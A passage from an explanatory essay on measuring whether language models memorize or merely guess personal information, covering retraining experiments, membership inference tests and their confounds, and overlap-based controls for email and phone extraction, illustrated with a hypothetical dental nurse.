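The narrowest option is to remove one exact passage. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) does this with pairs such as "I live in the" and "United States of America", while leaving the country's name everywhere else. This is the right way to find out whether a model memorized a particular sentence, but a poor test of whether it learned a fact about someone, because the fact may also appear in other sentences.

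A model retrained without a passage can still reproduce it word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half, deleted them from the training data and trained new models from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages word for word. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared any five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new models completed about 1%.

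The researchers found near-duplicates still in the data for every surviving passage they looked up. After the strictest filter, the surviving passages were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Near-duplicates and patterns like these probably also explain why Bordt and Pawelczyk's model could complete most of the removed text when they repeated the experiment.

A developer who wants to know what a model can recall about Halina therefore has to find every mention of her, including misspellings and pages that call her only "our Polish-speaking nurse". But if the filter is too broad and deletes every page about the clinic, the new model may also lose facts about the other staff and about dentistry in Leeds. Some of the difference between the two models' answers could then come from those losses rather than from the removal of Halina's data.

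### Facts that no single document states

A model can deduce a fact even when every statement of it has been removed from the training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave Paris and four other cities random names such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between these cities and well-known ones at least 2,000 kilometres away. No training example stated where City 50337 was. When asked which city a random name stood for, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had deduced to choose among foods from neighbouring countries, giving the right one an average probability of 57%.

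The fine-tuned models probably worked out the cities during training rather than while answering. A GPT-3.5 model without the fine-tuning essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt and didn't let it reason step by step. The fine-tuned models' answers therefore still count as recall, and a developer who finds no document stating a fact might wrongly conclude that the model must have inferred it from the prompt.

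However, the models had about 5,000 examples for each city, all in a narrow format with the same unusual name. Few private people are described so often and so consistently. Treutlein and colleagues also call the ability unreliable, especially when the hidden structure is complex. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so these limits may not hold for later models. The experiment shows that deleting explicit statements of a fact can fail to stop a model from learning it, but it doesn't show how often models piece together facts about ordinary people.

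Deduced facts also make it harder to assign an effect to one document. If a model needs two documents to deduce where a student studies, as in the example from Hartmann and colleagues, removing either one will eliminate the answer, so each seems to account for all of it. If both documents state the university outright, removing either one may change nothing, so neither seems to have contributed. Developers can address this by testing the documents together as well as separately. For City 50337, a developer would learn almost nothing from deleting one distance among thousands, but deleting all of them would remove the only basis for the answer.

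### Effects on other people

Removing one person's data can also change what a model reveals about somebody else. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted real email addresses from the Enron archive, each appearing once. They then gave the model 25,000 short pieces of web text to continue and counted the addresses it wrote.

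First they trained ten models on growing sets of addresses, from 10% of the total to all of them. With random sampling of the output, the model trained on every address produced 283 of them, while the model trained on half the addresses produced 57. The model trained on every address also produced over seven times as many from the first 10% as the model trained on that 10% alone. In 41 of 45 such comparisons, adding other people's addresses increased the number extracted from the original set.

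The researchers then removed the addresses that a model had revealed, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data, and repeated the same prompts. The new model revealed other addresses. It took four rounds before no more appeared, and different prompts might have found others. Removing a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. Developers judge unlearning methods, which try to delete data from a finished model, by how closely they match retraining after removal, so even ideal unlearning would have this side effect.

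Random variation between runs alone could have produced some new addresses. To check, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models without removing anything. The models trained after a removal revealed more new addresses than these controls in every trial. The newly exposed addresses had also been unusually probable under the original model, which suggests they were already close to appearing.

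Overlapping names seem to help make some addresses extractable. Some addresses became extractable only later in training, after the model had read other text that shared parts of them. When the researchers removed the overlapping text for 177 such addresses and repeated that stage of training, all but ten stopped appearing. However, some of the 177 might have disappeared after any change to the data. In a separate test with four addresses, the researchers replaced the later training data with a new selection, and the addresses became extractable in only 36% of trials on average.

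The effect of removing Halina's data therefore depends on who else is in the training set. A model might reveal her email address only because it was also trained on several other people's similar addresses. Zhang and colleagues use random subsets to average the effect over many possible sets of other people, whereas a single retraining measures it for one set. For the same reason, a developer who removes Halina's data should test what the new model reveals about other people, as well as whether it still answers questions about her.

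### The cost, and cheaper estimates

Training 400 models, each on a quarter of a collection, takes as much text as 100 training runs on the full collection. That was feasible for models of 112 million parameters, but Tiwari and colleagues call this kind of retraining impractical for production models. Even their test of 50 passages, with models of 124 million parameters, needed 50 retrained models for each random seed. They propose a score that needs no retraining and that correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorization in that test. Influence estimates also avoid retraining, by mathematically approximating the effect of removing training data.

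Ustaomeroglu and colleagues reduced the number of models to two. They split a collection into random halves, trained a model on each, and used each model as the reference for the other. For a sensitive passage of n tokens in the target model's half, the score is

TRA(x) = (1/n) Σ [log p_target(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − log p_reference(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)]

TRA stands for target reference advantage. If the target model gives a one-token diagnosis a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.05, the score is log(0.5/0.05) = log 10, or about 2.3. Anything the models could learn from either half mostly cancels out, so the score reflects what the target model learned from its own half. The two runs together use only as much text as one full run, and every record gets a score.

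The method works better for a whole collection than for one person. With a single pair of models, random differences between training runs can distort the score of any one record. The two models' training data also differs by half the collection, not just by Halina's page. If each half contains a page about her with the same fact, both models can learn it and the score won't reflect it. The researchers tested the method on fine-tuning, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well it would work on pretraining data, which is much larger and messier.

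Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter measure, which they call contextual memorization. Here "context" means general patterns in a language, not the text in a prompt, so the measure is unrelated to contextual inference. It uses the loss, which is the negative of the log-likelihood, so a lower loss means a better prediction. The score is

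(L*_without − L_with) / L*_without

L_with is a model's loss on a passage it was trained on. L*_without is the lowest loss on that passage that a model trained without it reaches at any stage of training. The paper's version of counterfactual memorization instead uses the second model's loss at the same stage of training as the first.

Suppose the first model has a loss of 0.5. The second model's loss was 0.8 at its best but has since risen to 1.0 because the model has begun to memorize other passages. Counterfactual memorization is then (1.0 − 0.5) / 1.0 = 0.5, while contextual memorization is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.375. The counterfactual score is higher because it includes the rise in the second model's loss. If the first model's loss were 0.9, the counterfactual score would be 0.1, but the contextual score would be zero because the second model had reached a lower loss without ever seeing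 the passage.

The exact calculation still needs a retrained model for each passage. To avoid this, Ghosh and colleagues used artificial languages, in which passages of similar frequency were about equally easy to learn. The model's result on an unseen passage of the same frequency could therefore stand in for the retrained model's result. Real biographies have no such known frequencies. A page about another dental nurse might be a poor substitute for Halina's, because that nurse's home town or languages might be much easier to guess.

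Some developers save copies of a model during training, and these checkpoints can replace retraining. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used difference-in-differences, a method from economics. It measures how much better a model predicts a batch of training text after training on it, then subtracts the improvement on text that the model never trains on. For instance, if the average log-likelihood of the batch rises from −520 to −490 while that of the unseen text rises from −518 to −495, the estimated effect of training on the batch is 30 − 23 = 7. The estimate is valid only if both log-likelihoods would have risen equally without training on the batch.

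The researchers applied this to the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Memorization was stronger and lasted longer in the larger models, and the pattern in small models was a good predictor of the pattern in large ones. By the end of the first pass through the data, the models had forgotten many earlier batches, and memorization was strongest for the most recent ones. These estimates describe a particular finished model, whereas Zhang and colleagues averaged over many models. But the estimates are averages over groups of batches, so they can't show whether that model memorized one person's page.

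A complaint about a chatbot concerns one person and one model. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured effects at that scale by inserting a passage about one person into a model's training data, though only in models with 124 million parameters. They trained 32 models from eight random starting points. Models with the same starting point were identical until step 200 of 9,536, when the researchers replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a training batch. In one version, the new row contained a passage about a real person, Jimmie Nicol, and in another it contained a similar passage about an invented one, Gizmo Harrington. The rest of the training was the same, so any later difference had to come from the new text.

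Fifty steps later, for all eight starting points, the models trained on a passage predicted it slightly better than the models trained on the other one. At the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect a difference. For the invented person, their test could have detected an effect smaller than the early one, so the effect had almost certainly shrunk. For Nicol, the early effect was 0.044, but the final test could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.079, so the models may or may not have forgotten the passage. Lesci and colleagues' results would also lead us to expect forgetting when a passage is inserted early in a small model's training, so the finding may not apply to a page that appears near the end of a large model's training.

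To run the same test for Halina, a developer would need the exact order of the training data and a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the first page that mentions her. The developer could then repeat the rest of the training without her pages. This would take fairly little compute if all her pages came late in training, but nearly as much as the original run if even one came early.

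## Testing whether a document was in the training data

Most people with a question about a chatbot cannot retrain the model or go back and plant a canary in its training data, so they have only the finished model and perhaps a copy of a document that mentions someone. Membership inference is designed for this situation. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defines the task as deciding whether a given record was in the training data, using access to the model's outputs. One of the paper's datasets came from hospital discharges, where membership alone reveals something private about a patient.

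Researchers call a document a "member" if it was in the training data and a "non-member" if it was not. In Halina's case, they would test whether the clinic's newsletter is a member.

### From the loss to the likelihood ratio

The simplest test uses the model's average loss per token on the document. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so a low loss is some evidence that the document was in the training data. The tester chooses a threshold and classifies every document with a loss below it as training data. Calculating the loss requires the probability the model assigns to each token in the document, so the tester needs either the model's weights or a service that reports those probabilities.

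However, some text is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it. A score called Min-K% is meant to correct for this by averaging the loss over only the least probable K% of tokens. Any good model would predict most of the words in the newsletter's sentence about Halina, but "Tuesdays" is much harder to guess. Suppose a ten-token sentence has two difficult tokens, with losses of 4 and 6, and the other eight have a combined loss of 2. The average loss is 1.2. With K set to 20, the Min-K% score is the average loss of the two difficult tokens, 5. If training on the sentence halves the loss on those two tokens, the average loss falls by only 0.5, while the Min-K% score falls by 2.5.

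A later version, Min-K%++, compares each token's log-probability with those of all the other possible next tokens, so the tester needs the model's full list of probabilities at every step. Another score, zlib, divides the loss by the document's compressed size to correct for repetitive text. All of these scores need only the target model, which is the model being tested.

A better correction is to measure how difficult the document is for a second model that never trained on it:

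score(x) = L_target(x) − L_reference(x)

L is the loss, and a strongly negative score suggests membership. For a fine-tuned model, the obvious reference is the same model before fine-tuning, which Mitchell and colleagues used for the Enron emails. A pretrained model has no obvious reference, because the reference should have been trained on similar text but not on the same documents, and large web collections overlap. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several references and found that most worked poorly.

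The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, uses many reference models, which the tester trains on random halves of a pool of documents. As with counterfactual memorization, this gives one group of models trained with the document and one trained without it. The document's losses under the two groups form two distributions, and the tester checks which of them better fits the target model's loss ℓ:

Λ(x) = p(ℓ | trained with x) / p(ℓ | trained without x)

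If the target model's loss on the document is three times as probable among models trained with the document as among models trained without it, the likelihood ratio Λ is 3. LiRA uses this ratio to infer whether the target was trained on the document. The tester needs the target's loss, data similar to its training data, knowledge of how the developer trained it, and enough computing power to train dozens or hundreds of models.

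### Near-chance results and misleading successes

By 2023, researchers had reported AUROCs above 0.7 for pretrained language models. Duan and colleagues then ran five kinds of test on the Pythia models, taking members from the training portion of the Pile, a public text collection, and non-members from its test portion. Every AUROC was below 0.6 except on computer code, where some reached about 0.7. For the largest model on Wikipedia text, the loss had an AUROC of 0.516, meaning that a random member had a lower loss than a random non-member 51.6% of the time. The reference score did best, at 0.579.

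Duan and colleagues give two likely reasons. Developers train large models on so much text, usually for about one pass, that a single document may leave little trace. Documents outside the training data also share a lot of wording with documents in it. In the Wikipedia test articles, 32.5% of seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the training data.

The researchers then replaced the non-members with Wikipedia articles from August 2023 or later, while the members all dated from before March 2020. The reference score's AUROC rose from 0.579 to 0.796 for the same model. The newer articles used newer terms and shared less wording with the training data, so the test was partly detecting the articles' dates.

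Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how common this fault was by building classifiers that did not use the target model at all. These classifiers beat the best reported attack on all eight published test sets they examined. In one test set, WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from 2023 or later. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best published attack on WikiMIA detected 43.2% of members, a rule based only on the dates in the text detected 52.3%, and a classifier based on which words appeared detected 94.7%.

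Careful selection did not always remove the differences between members and non-members. In one set of scientific papers, the non-members all came from the month just after the training data ended, to keep the dates close. But many members were years older, and Das and colleagues could identify some of them because those papers cited nothing recent. Even when members and non-members came from neighbouring months, the later papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4" or a tag used for one conference's submissions.

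This makes some recent results hard to interpret. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train the target model further, rewarding it for reconstructing the rest of a document from its opening. They expect members to be easier to reconstruct. The attack requires the weights, and it beat the older scores on every set of pretraining data they tried. Its AUROC on scientific papers was 0.924, but the non-members were again later papers. On book passages it scored 0.784, while Das and colleagues' classifier had scored 0.914 on the same test set without using the language model. The most informative figure is probably 0.606, from a set that pairs versions of Wikipedia articles from before and after the cutoff to reduce differences in date. Min-K%++ scored 0.506 on that set, so the new method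 does seem to detect something that the older scores miss, though not much.

### Strong attacks

The near-chance results could mean that membership is hard to detect or that the tests were weak. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran LiRA on them (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). They chose each model's training documents at random, so members and non-members did not differ systematically.

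With 128 reference models and one pass through a typical amount of data, LiRA's AUROC peaked at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and was 0.553 for the largest model. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 made almost no difference in the one test of that change. More passes through the data did help, and one model's AUROC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

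LiRA's results for individual documents were also unstable. For many documents in the training data, it had close to a 50% chance of classifying them correctly, and the result could change with the order of that data. Someone who tested the same page on two almost identical models could therefore get different answers.

### Inserting documents at random

Random insertion removes the fault that Das and colleagues found. If a coin flip decides which documents go into the training data, members and non-members have the same dates, topics and styles on average, and a classifier that ignores the model can do no better than chance. The Hubble models meet this condition because Wei and colleagues chose at random how many copies of each record to include. The following AUROCs are for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, with records with zero copies as the non-members.

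| Copies | Biographies, loss | Biographies, Min-K%++ | Little-known books, loss | Little-known books, Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.571 | 0.539 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.686 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| 16 | 0.897 | 0.892 | 0.732 | 0.813 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.949 |

A document that appears once in the training data is barely detectable, while one that appears 64 times is almost always detected. At 16 copies, the biographies were easier to detect than the book passages, perhaps because each biography contains random details that a model can predict only by memorizing them. The more elaborate score worked better than the plain loss at low duplicate counts but, to Wei and colleagues' surprise, slightly worse at high ones.

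In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic test of a single copy. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the model's data and training recipe. They paired documents by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to choose one from each pair. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's training, replacing some of the text with the chosen documents. Their reference was the institute's own model, which was trained on the same data except for the replacements and so was a closer match than any real attacker would have.

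For documents that were new to the model and inserted once, the reference score had an AUROC of 0.767, while scores without a reference stayed within 0.07 of chance. But when the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of documents that weren't in the training data, the test caught only 3.8% of those that were. A refined score with a separate threshold for each source of text caught 31.4%, although the researchers devised that analysis after fixing their original plan. For scientific papers with repeated copies, the test began to catch most of the papers in the training data at between four and eight copies.

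A real attacker could come close to these results if the developer had published the training recipe. Using a reference model trained on the same data in a different order preserved 92% of the AUROC's advantage over chance, giving an AUROC of about 0.75. Tuning the model into a chatbot left 89% of the average effect on log-likelihood.

Without the matched pairs, even an almost perfect reference model could mislead a tester. Scientific papers held out of the new model's training data became easier for it to predict, by 0.042 per token, because it had trained on other scientific papers. Training on a paper itself added only a further 0.023 per token. A tester who compared the two models on one paper could easily mistake the general improvement for evidence that the paper was in the training data.

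Some real training data can be searched for exact counts of how often a sentence appears, although those counts are not randomly assigned. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) used a public index to count how often sentences from six classic novels appeared in the training data of OLMo 2 and Pythia. He made most of the non-members by changing one word of a sentence to a near-synonym and checking that the new version never appeared. Using the loss of OLMo 2 1B to tell members from non-members gave an AUROC of 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999. Only famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, scored much higher, at 0.83. There were only twelve of these lines, and the effect of their number of copies cannot be separated from that of their fame.

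Even the 0.6 may not reflect memory. The model gave the original sentence a lower loss than the edited one in over 90% of pairs, but the gap was about the same for sentences with one copy as for those with a hundred. Nik Khah concludes that the model was responding to the author's better choice of word. The choice of non-members also affected the result for the famous lines, where the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.94 when he replaced the edited sentences with prose written for the purpose.

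Several differences between the two tests may explain why the Hubble scores were already high at 16 copies. Hubble's biographies contain random details and are longer than these sentences, which have 10 to 16 words. Each edited sentence also differs from a member by only one word, so the model had usually trained on most of its text. And OLMo 2 1B is a smaller model trained on about eight times as much text, which should reduce the effect of each copy. A duplicate count is therefore a poor guide to detectability without the length and type of the text and the size of the training data.

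### How many flagged documents are members

A test with few false positives can still be wrong most of the time if members are rare among the documents it checks. Let π be the share of candidates that are members, T the share of members that the test detects and F its false-positive rate. The share of flagged documents that really are members is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

If 1% of 10,000 web pages are members, a test with a detection rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 20 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members. About 17% of the 119 flagged pages would then be members. With a detection rate of 3.8%, as in Banaei and colleagues' main result, about 4% of the flagged pages would be members.

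If half of 10,000 pages are members, the test with the 20% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate flags 1,000 members and 50 non-members, so about 95% of the flagged pages are members. A flag is therefore strong evidence of membership for a page from a website that the developer is known to have collected heavily, but weak evidence for a page picked from the whole web. Lowering the false-positive rate also helps, but if only 1% of the pages were members, it would have to fall to about 0.2% for half of the flagged pages to be members.

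This also affects how to read Hayes and colleagues' results. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA rated most likely to be members of one model's training data, 713 were members. Half of the documents in the pool were members. If only 1% had been, about 2% of the flagged documents would have been members at the same error rates.

### Whether a test can prove training on someone's data

The base-rate calculation assumes the tester knows the false-positive rate, which is how often a model trained without the document would give the same result. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody outside the company can know this rate for a commercial model. Measuring it would mean retraining the model many times without the document, and outsiders have neither the training data nor the training method.

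Other documents are a poor substitute. Pages published after the training data ended differ in date from those in the training data, as in the faulty test sets. Unpublished drafts avoid that problem but create another, because publishing a document changes what other people write. The researchers imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of the books would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because so many web pages mention Harry Potter. Similarly, if the clinic's draft had said "Thursdays" and a local directory copied "Tuesdays" from the published newsletter, a model trained on the directory but not the newsletter might assign a higher probability to the newsletter's version.

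Zhang, Das and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. The first is a canary. If the clinic had hidden a random nine-digit number in its page, the probability of that number ranking among the model's top k by chance would be at most k / 10⁹, however the developer trained the model. The second is a watermark, a hidden random pattern in the choice of words, which a model trained on the text may partly reproduce. The third is extraction, in which a short prompt makes the model write out a long passage that it would be very unlikely to produce by chance. Canaries and watermarks have to be in place before the developer collects the page, so they can't be used to test a newsletter that is already online.

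Banaei and colleagues' results somewhat weaken the case against membership tests, at least for open models and whole collections. Averaging over a collection partly cancels out the differences between documents. With the ideal reference, the test needed 13 matched pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It needed 14 pairs with a reference trained on the same data in another order, and 87 with the published version from before the final stage of training. But each pair must include a comparable document that the developer is known not to have used. To use the test, a person with a long-running blog would need to have kept a random selection of posts offline. The test doesn't suit Halina's case because she has only one newsletter, which somebody else wrote.

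Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests also often flag documents that were not in the training data but resemble one that was. A company accused of using someone's data could point to these errors in court. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, deliberately altered training data so that tests gave the wrong answer about a chosen document, even when texts with nearly the same meaning as a training document also counted as part of the training data.

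### Membership and knowledge of a person

Correctly identifying a document as training data does not show that the model can recall a fact from it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training documents that LiRA had identified, giving the model the first 50 tokens of each and measuring how likely it was to write the next 50. Even the easiest document would take an attacker about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They found no relationship between how detectable a document was and how easy it was to extract. As with canaries, a trace that a test can detect may be too weak for the model to produce the fact, so a positive result for the newsletter would not show that the model can name the day when Halina interprets.

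A negative result doesn't rule out recall either, because the model may know the fact from another document. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token with a random one in texts from the training data ("members"). The tests often rated these altered copies as less likely to be members than real non-members, although the copies kept nearly all the information. The tests also classed most copies as non-members when 5% of the tokens were replaced with words of similar meaning. But Duan and colleagues point out that any paraphrase of "Product launch in Q2, 2025" reveals the same secret. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes exact membership as a blurred target for the same reason.

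Suppose the newsletter was never in the training data, but a directory page listing "Polish interpreting, Tuesdays, H. Brzostek-Lowe" was. A perfect test would show that the newsletter was not in the training data, but the model could still recall the day from the directory. Ruling out recall would require testing every page that gives the day, and a person who complains about a chatbot's answer often has only that answer and no documents to test.

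## Checking whether the prompt gave the answer away

Someone who complains about a chatbot's answer may have no documents to test, but they usually still have the prompt. If the prompt contained most of the answer, or if the model would give the same answer after almost any text, a correct reply is weak evidence of recall. Researchers have developed a control for each case, and both need only one trained model, with no planted records or retraining.

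Email addresses are a useful test because they are personal but often easy to guess. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) reports that more than half of the addresses in its dataset followed a recognisable pattern based on the owner's name. The paper therefore compares language models with a simple set of rules. Given the name Jane Doe and the domain xyz.com, the rules produce jdoe@xyz.com, and a model that writes this address may also have guessed it from the prompt rather than recalled it. The name is an example of a cue, which is anything in the prompt that makes the right answer predictable without training on data about the person.

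### Measuring the overlap between prompt and answer

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of an answer the prompt already spells out. For a prompt p and an answer s, the overlap is

c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

LCS is the length of the longest common substring, the longest unbroken run of characters found in both the prompt and the answer, and |s| is the length of the answer. The software first converts everything to lower case and removes spaces and punctuation. For an email address, it calculates separate overlaps for the part before the @ sign and for the domain without its ending, such as ".com", then averages them, weighted by the length of each part.

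Suppose the prompt is "The email of Halina Brzostek-Lowe is" and the right answer is halinabrzosteklowe@gmail.com. All 18 characters before the @ sign appear in the prompt in one run, so their overlap is 1. The domain, "gmail", shares four of its five letters with the word "email", so its overlap is 0.8. The overall overlap is (18 × 1 + 5 × 0.8) / 23, or about 0.96.

If Halina's address were kettle47@gmail.com, no two neighbouring characters before the @ sign would match anything in the prompt, so the overlap for that part would be 1/8. The overall overlap would be (8 × 0.125 + 5 × 0.8) / 13, or about 0.38. Most of that comes from the letters "mail", which "gmail" shares with the word "email" in the prompt, so a moderate overlap doesn't always mean the prompt revealed much about the person.

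Luo and colleagues then calculate how often the model produces the right answer when the overlap is below a threshold τ:

HR(τ) = P(the model produces s | c(s, p) < τ)

They call success under this restriction "cue-resistant memorization." A threshold of 0.5 would exclude the address made from Halina's name and keep kettle47.

### Results in 32 languages

The researchers tested three multilingual models from the mGPT family, the largest with 13 billion parameters. All three were trained on mC4, a public collection of web pages, so the researchers could check what was in the training data. From mC4 they extracted the names, email addresses and phone numbers of about 48,750 people in 32 languages. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number and counted a hit if the exact string appeared in the next 15 tokens.

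| Model and detail | Completed correctly | Average overlap, hits | Average overlap, misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, email | 1.08% (527) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 13 billion, phone | 0.23% (118) | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 1.3 billion, email | 0.75% (364) | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 billion, phone | 0.19% (91) | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 560 million, email | 0.23% (111) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 560 million, phone | 0.03% (17) | 0.89 | 0.18 |

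The averages alone don't prove that the models were guessing, because contact pages often put a person's name just before their address, and a model that had memorized such pages would also produce hits with high overlap. Stronger evidence is that the hit rate was close to zero for email addresses with an overlap below 0.5. If the models had memorized many addresses, some of those should have been hard to guess, and the models should have completed them too.

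Most of the phone numbers have an equally simple explanation. The prompt often contained a fax number or another extension that differed from the right answer by only one or two digits. French pages, which had many near-duplicate numbers, supplied half of the 13-billion-parameter model's phone hits.

There were a few exceptions. The largest model completed an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish one with an overlap of 0.33. These are among the best candidates for recall in the study. It also completed a Belarusian email address with an overlap of zero, but that case is less clear because the formula compares characters. It finds no overlap between a name in Cyrillic and the same name in Latin letters, even though a model may be able to convert one to the other.

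In another test, the prompt gave the person's name, sometimes with their phone number, and asked for the email address. Across six versions of the prompt, the largest model was right 172 times, or 0.06% of the time. Of those addresses, 143 were at Gmail, and the part before the @ sign had an average overlap of 0.95 with the prompt. The model had completed only three of the correct addresses from the original web text. If it had stored the addresses, we would expect it to get more of the same ones right in both tests.

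Luo and colleagues also removed all personal cues by asking for lists of email addresses or phone numbers. About 0.3% of what the largest model wrote matched real details, including 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers. They consider this negligible, partly because the output often included generic addresses beginning with "info" or "service". The phone numbers are harder to dismiss, but a random number in a valid format will sometimes belong to someone. We would need to know how often that happens to estimate how many numbers the model recalled.

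### Real recall of a guessable answer

Suppose Halina's email address is her name at Gmail, and hundreds of pages in the training data contain it. A model could have memorized the address, yet the overlap of 0.96 would exclude it from the count. Luo and colleagues say a valid test of memorization requires low overlap, but a model can memorize an address even when the overlap is high. High overlap shows only that the model could have guessed the address.

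Guessable addresses may also be easier to memorize. Borkar and colleagues compared email addresses with the same first name, using a simple classifier to predict which a model would begin to reveal after further training. Addresses that shared more character sequences with the later training text were more likely to appear. Familiar names and domains can therefore help a model recall an address as well as guess it, so a test that excludes high-overlap addresses may exclude the ones the model is most likely to recall.

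The best response to this objection is to compare these results with those for addresses the models had never been trained on. Luo and colleagues collected 16,826 examples and removed any address that appeared in the training data. At every level of overlap, the models completed these new addresses about as often as the ones from the training data. The log-likelihoods of the two groups also rose similarly with overlap. If recall had produced many of the high-overlap hits, the models should have done better on addresses they had been trained on.

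This comparison also covers guessable addresses, so it avoids the main weakness of the threshold. But because it uses group averages, it can't show whether the model recalled or guessed any one person's address. The model could also have memorized a few heavily repeated addresses without a visible change in the curve.

The membership tests support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Eight kinds of test on text containing email addresses had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60. The researchers subtracted any result below 0.5 from 1, so 0.47 became 0.53, and chance variation could only raise the reported figures. A near-chance membership result also doesn't rule out recall.

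### Comparing the answer with random prefixes

An answer can be easy to predict even when none of its letters appear in the prompt. After "I live in the", a model may well continue with "United States of America" because the phrase is so common. Tiwari and colleagues designed their measure, prior-aware memorization, for this problem. Call the opening of a training passage the prefix, p, and its continuation s. By Bayes' rule,

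P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

The continuation can therefore be probable for two reasons. It may be common in general, which makes P(s) high, or it may be strongly linked to this prefix, which makes P(p | s) / P(p) high. Dividing both sides by P(s) isolates the second reason:

P(s | p) / P(s) = P(p | s) / P(p)

The left side is easier to calculate. P(s | p) comes directly from the model, and P(s) is the average probability of the continuation after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. If a model gives "United States of America" a probability of 0.2 after "I live in the", and 0.10, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03 after four random prefixes, the average is 0.05 and the ratio is 4. If the name of an obscure club also has a probability of 0.2 after its own prefix, but averages only 0.0001 after the random ones, its ratio is 2,000. A test that used only P(s | p) would treat the two phrases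 alike.

The researchers used 5,000 random prefixes and counted a passage as memorized only if it met two conditions. The continuation had to be likely enough after its own prefix for someone to extract it, which for a four-token name meant a probability of at least 0.01. The ratio also had to exceed the average ratio for a set of stock phrases, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration", each split in half.

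The earlier check against retraining supports using the ratio to rank passages. On 50 passages, the correlation was 0.71, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.65. At the top of the scale, the ratio rose more slowly than counterfactual memorization. Training on a passage can also make its continuation more likely after random prefixes, which increases the ratio's denominator and hides part of the effect of training.

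A second check used artificial training sets with different mixtures of exact copies and near-duplicates of a target passage. The near-duplicates shared only 20% of their tokens with the target. The mixtures ranged from 180 near-duplicates and no exact copies to 60 exact copies and no near-duplicates. Both the ratio and counterfactual memorization rose as exact copies replaced near-duplicates.

Tiwari and colleagues then applied the measure to Meta's OPT and LLaMA models, with up to 13 billion parameters. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that a simple completion test would label as memorized failed the stricter test. The failure rate was highest for names of people, places and organisations. Even among 1,000 passages known to appear only once in a public training collection, around 40% failed. Larger models memorized more sequences by this measure, but those sequences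 made up a smaller share of all the sequences they could complete.

The percentages depend partly on the stock phrases. "Thank you for your" makes "time and consideration" far more likely than a random web page would, so to pass, a name has to be more closely tied to its prefix than an ordinary polite phrase is. But the number of four-token names that passed hardly changed until the researchers lowered the required ratio by more than half. Boilerplate can also pass. The high-scoring examples included a shop's refund policy, and the software licences that made up many of the passages Bordt and Pawelczyk's model could complete might pass too.

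### Common knowledge and guesses from a name

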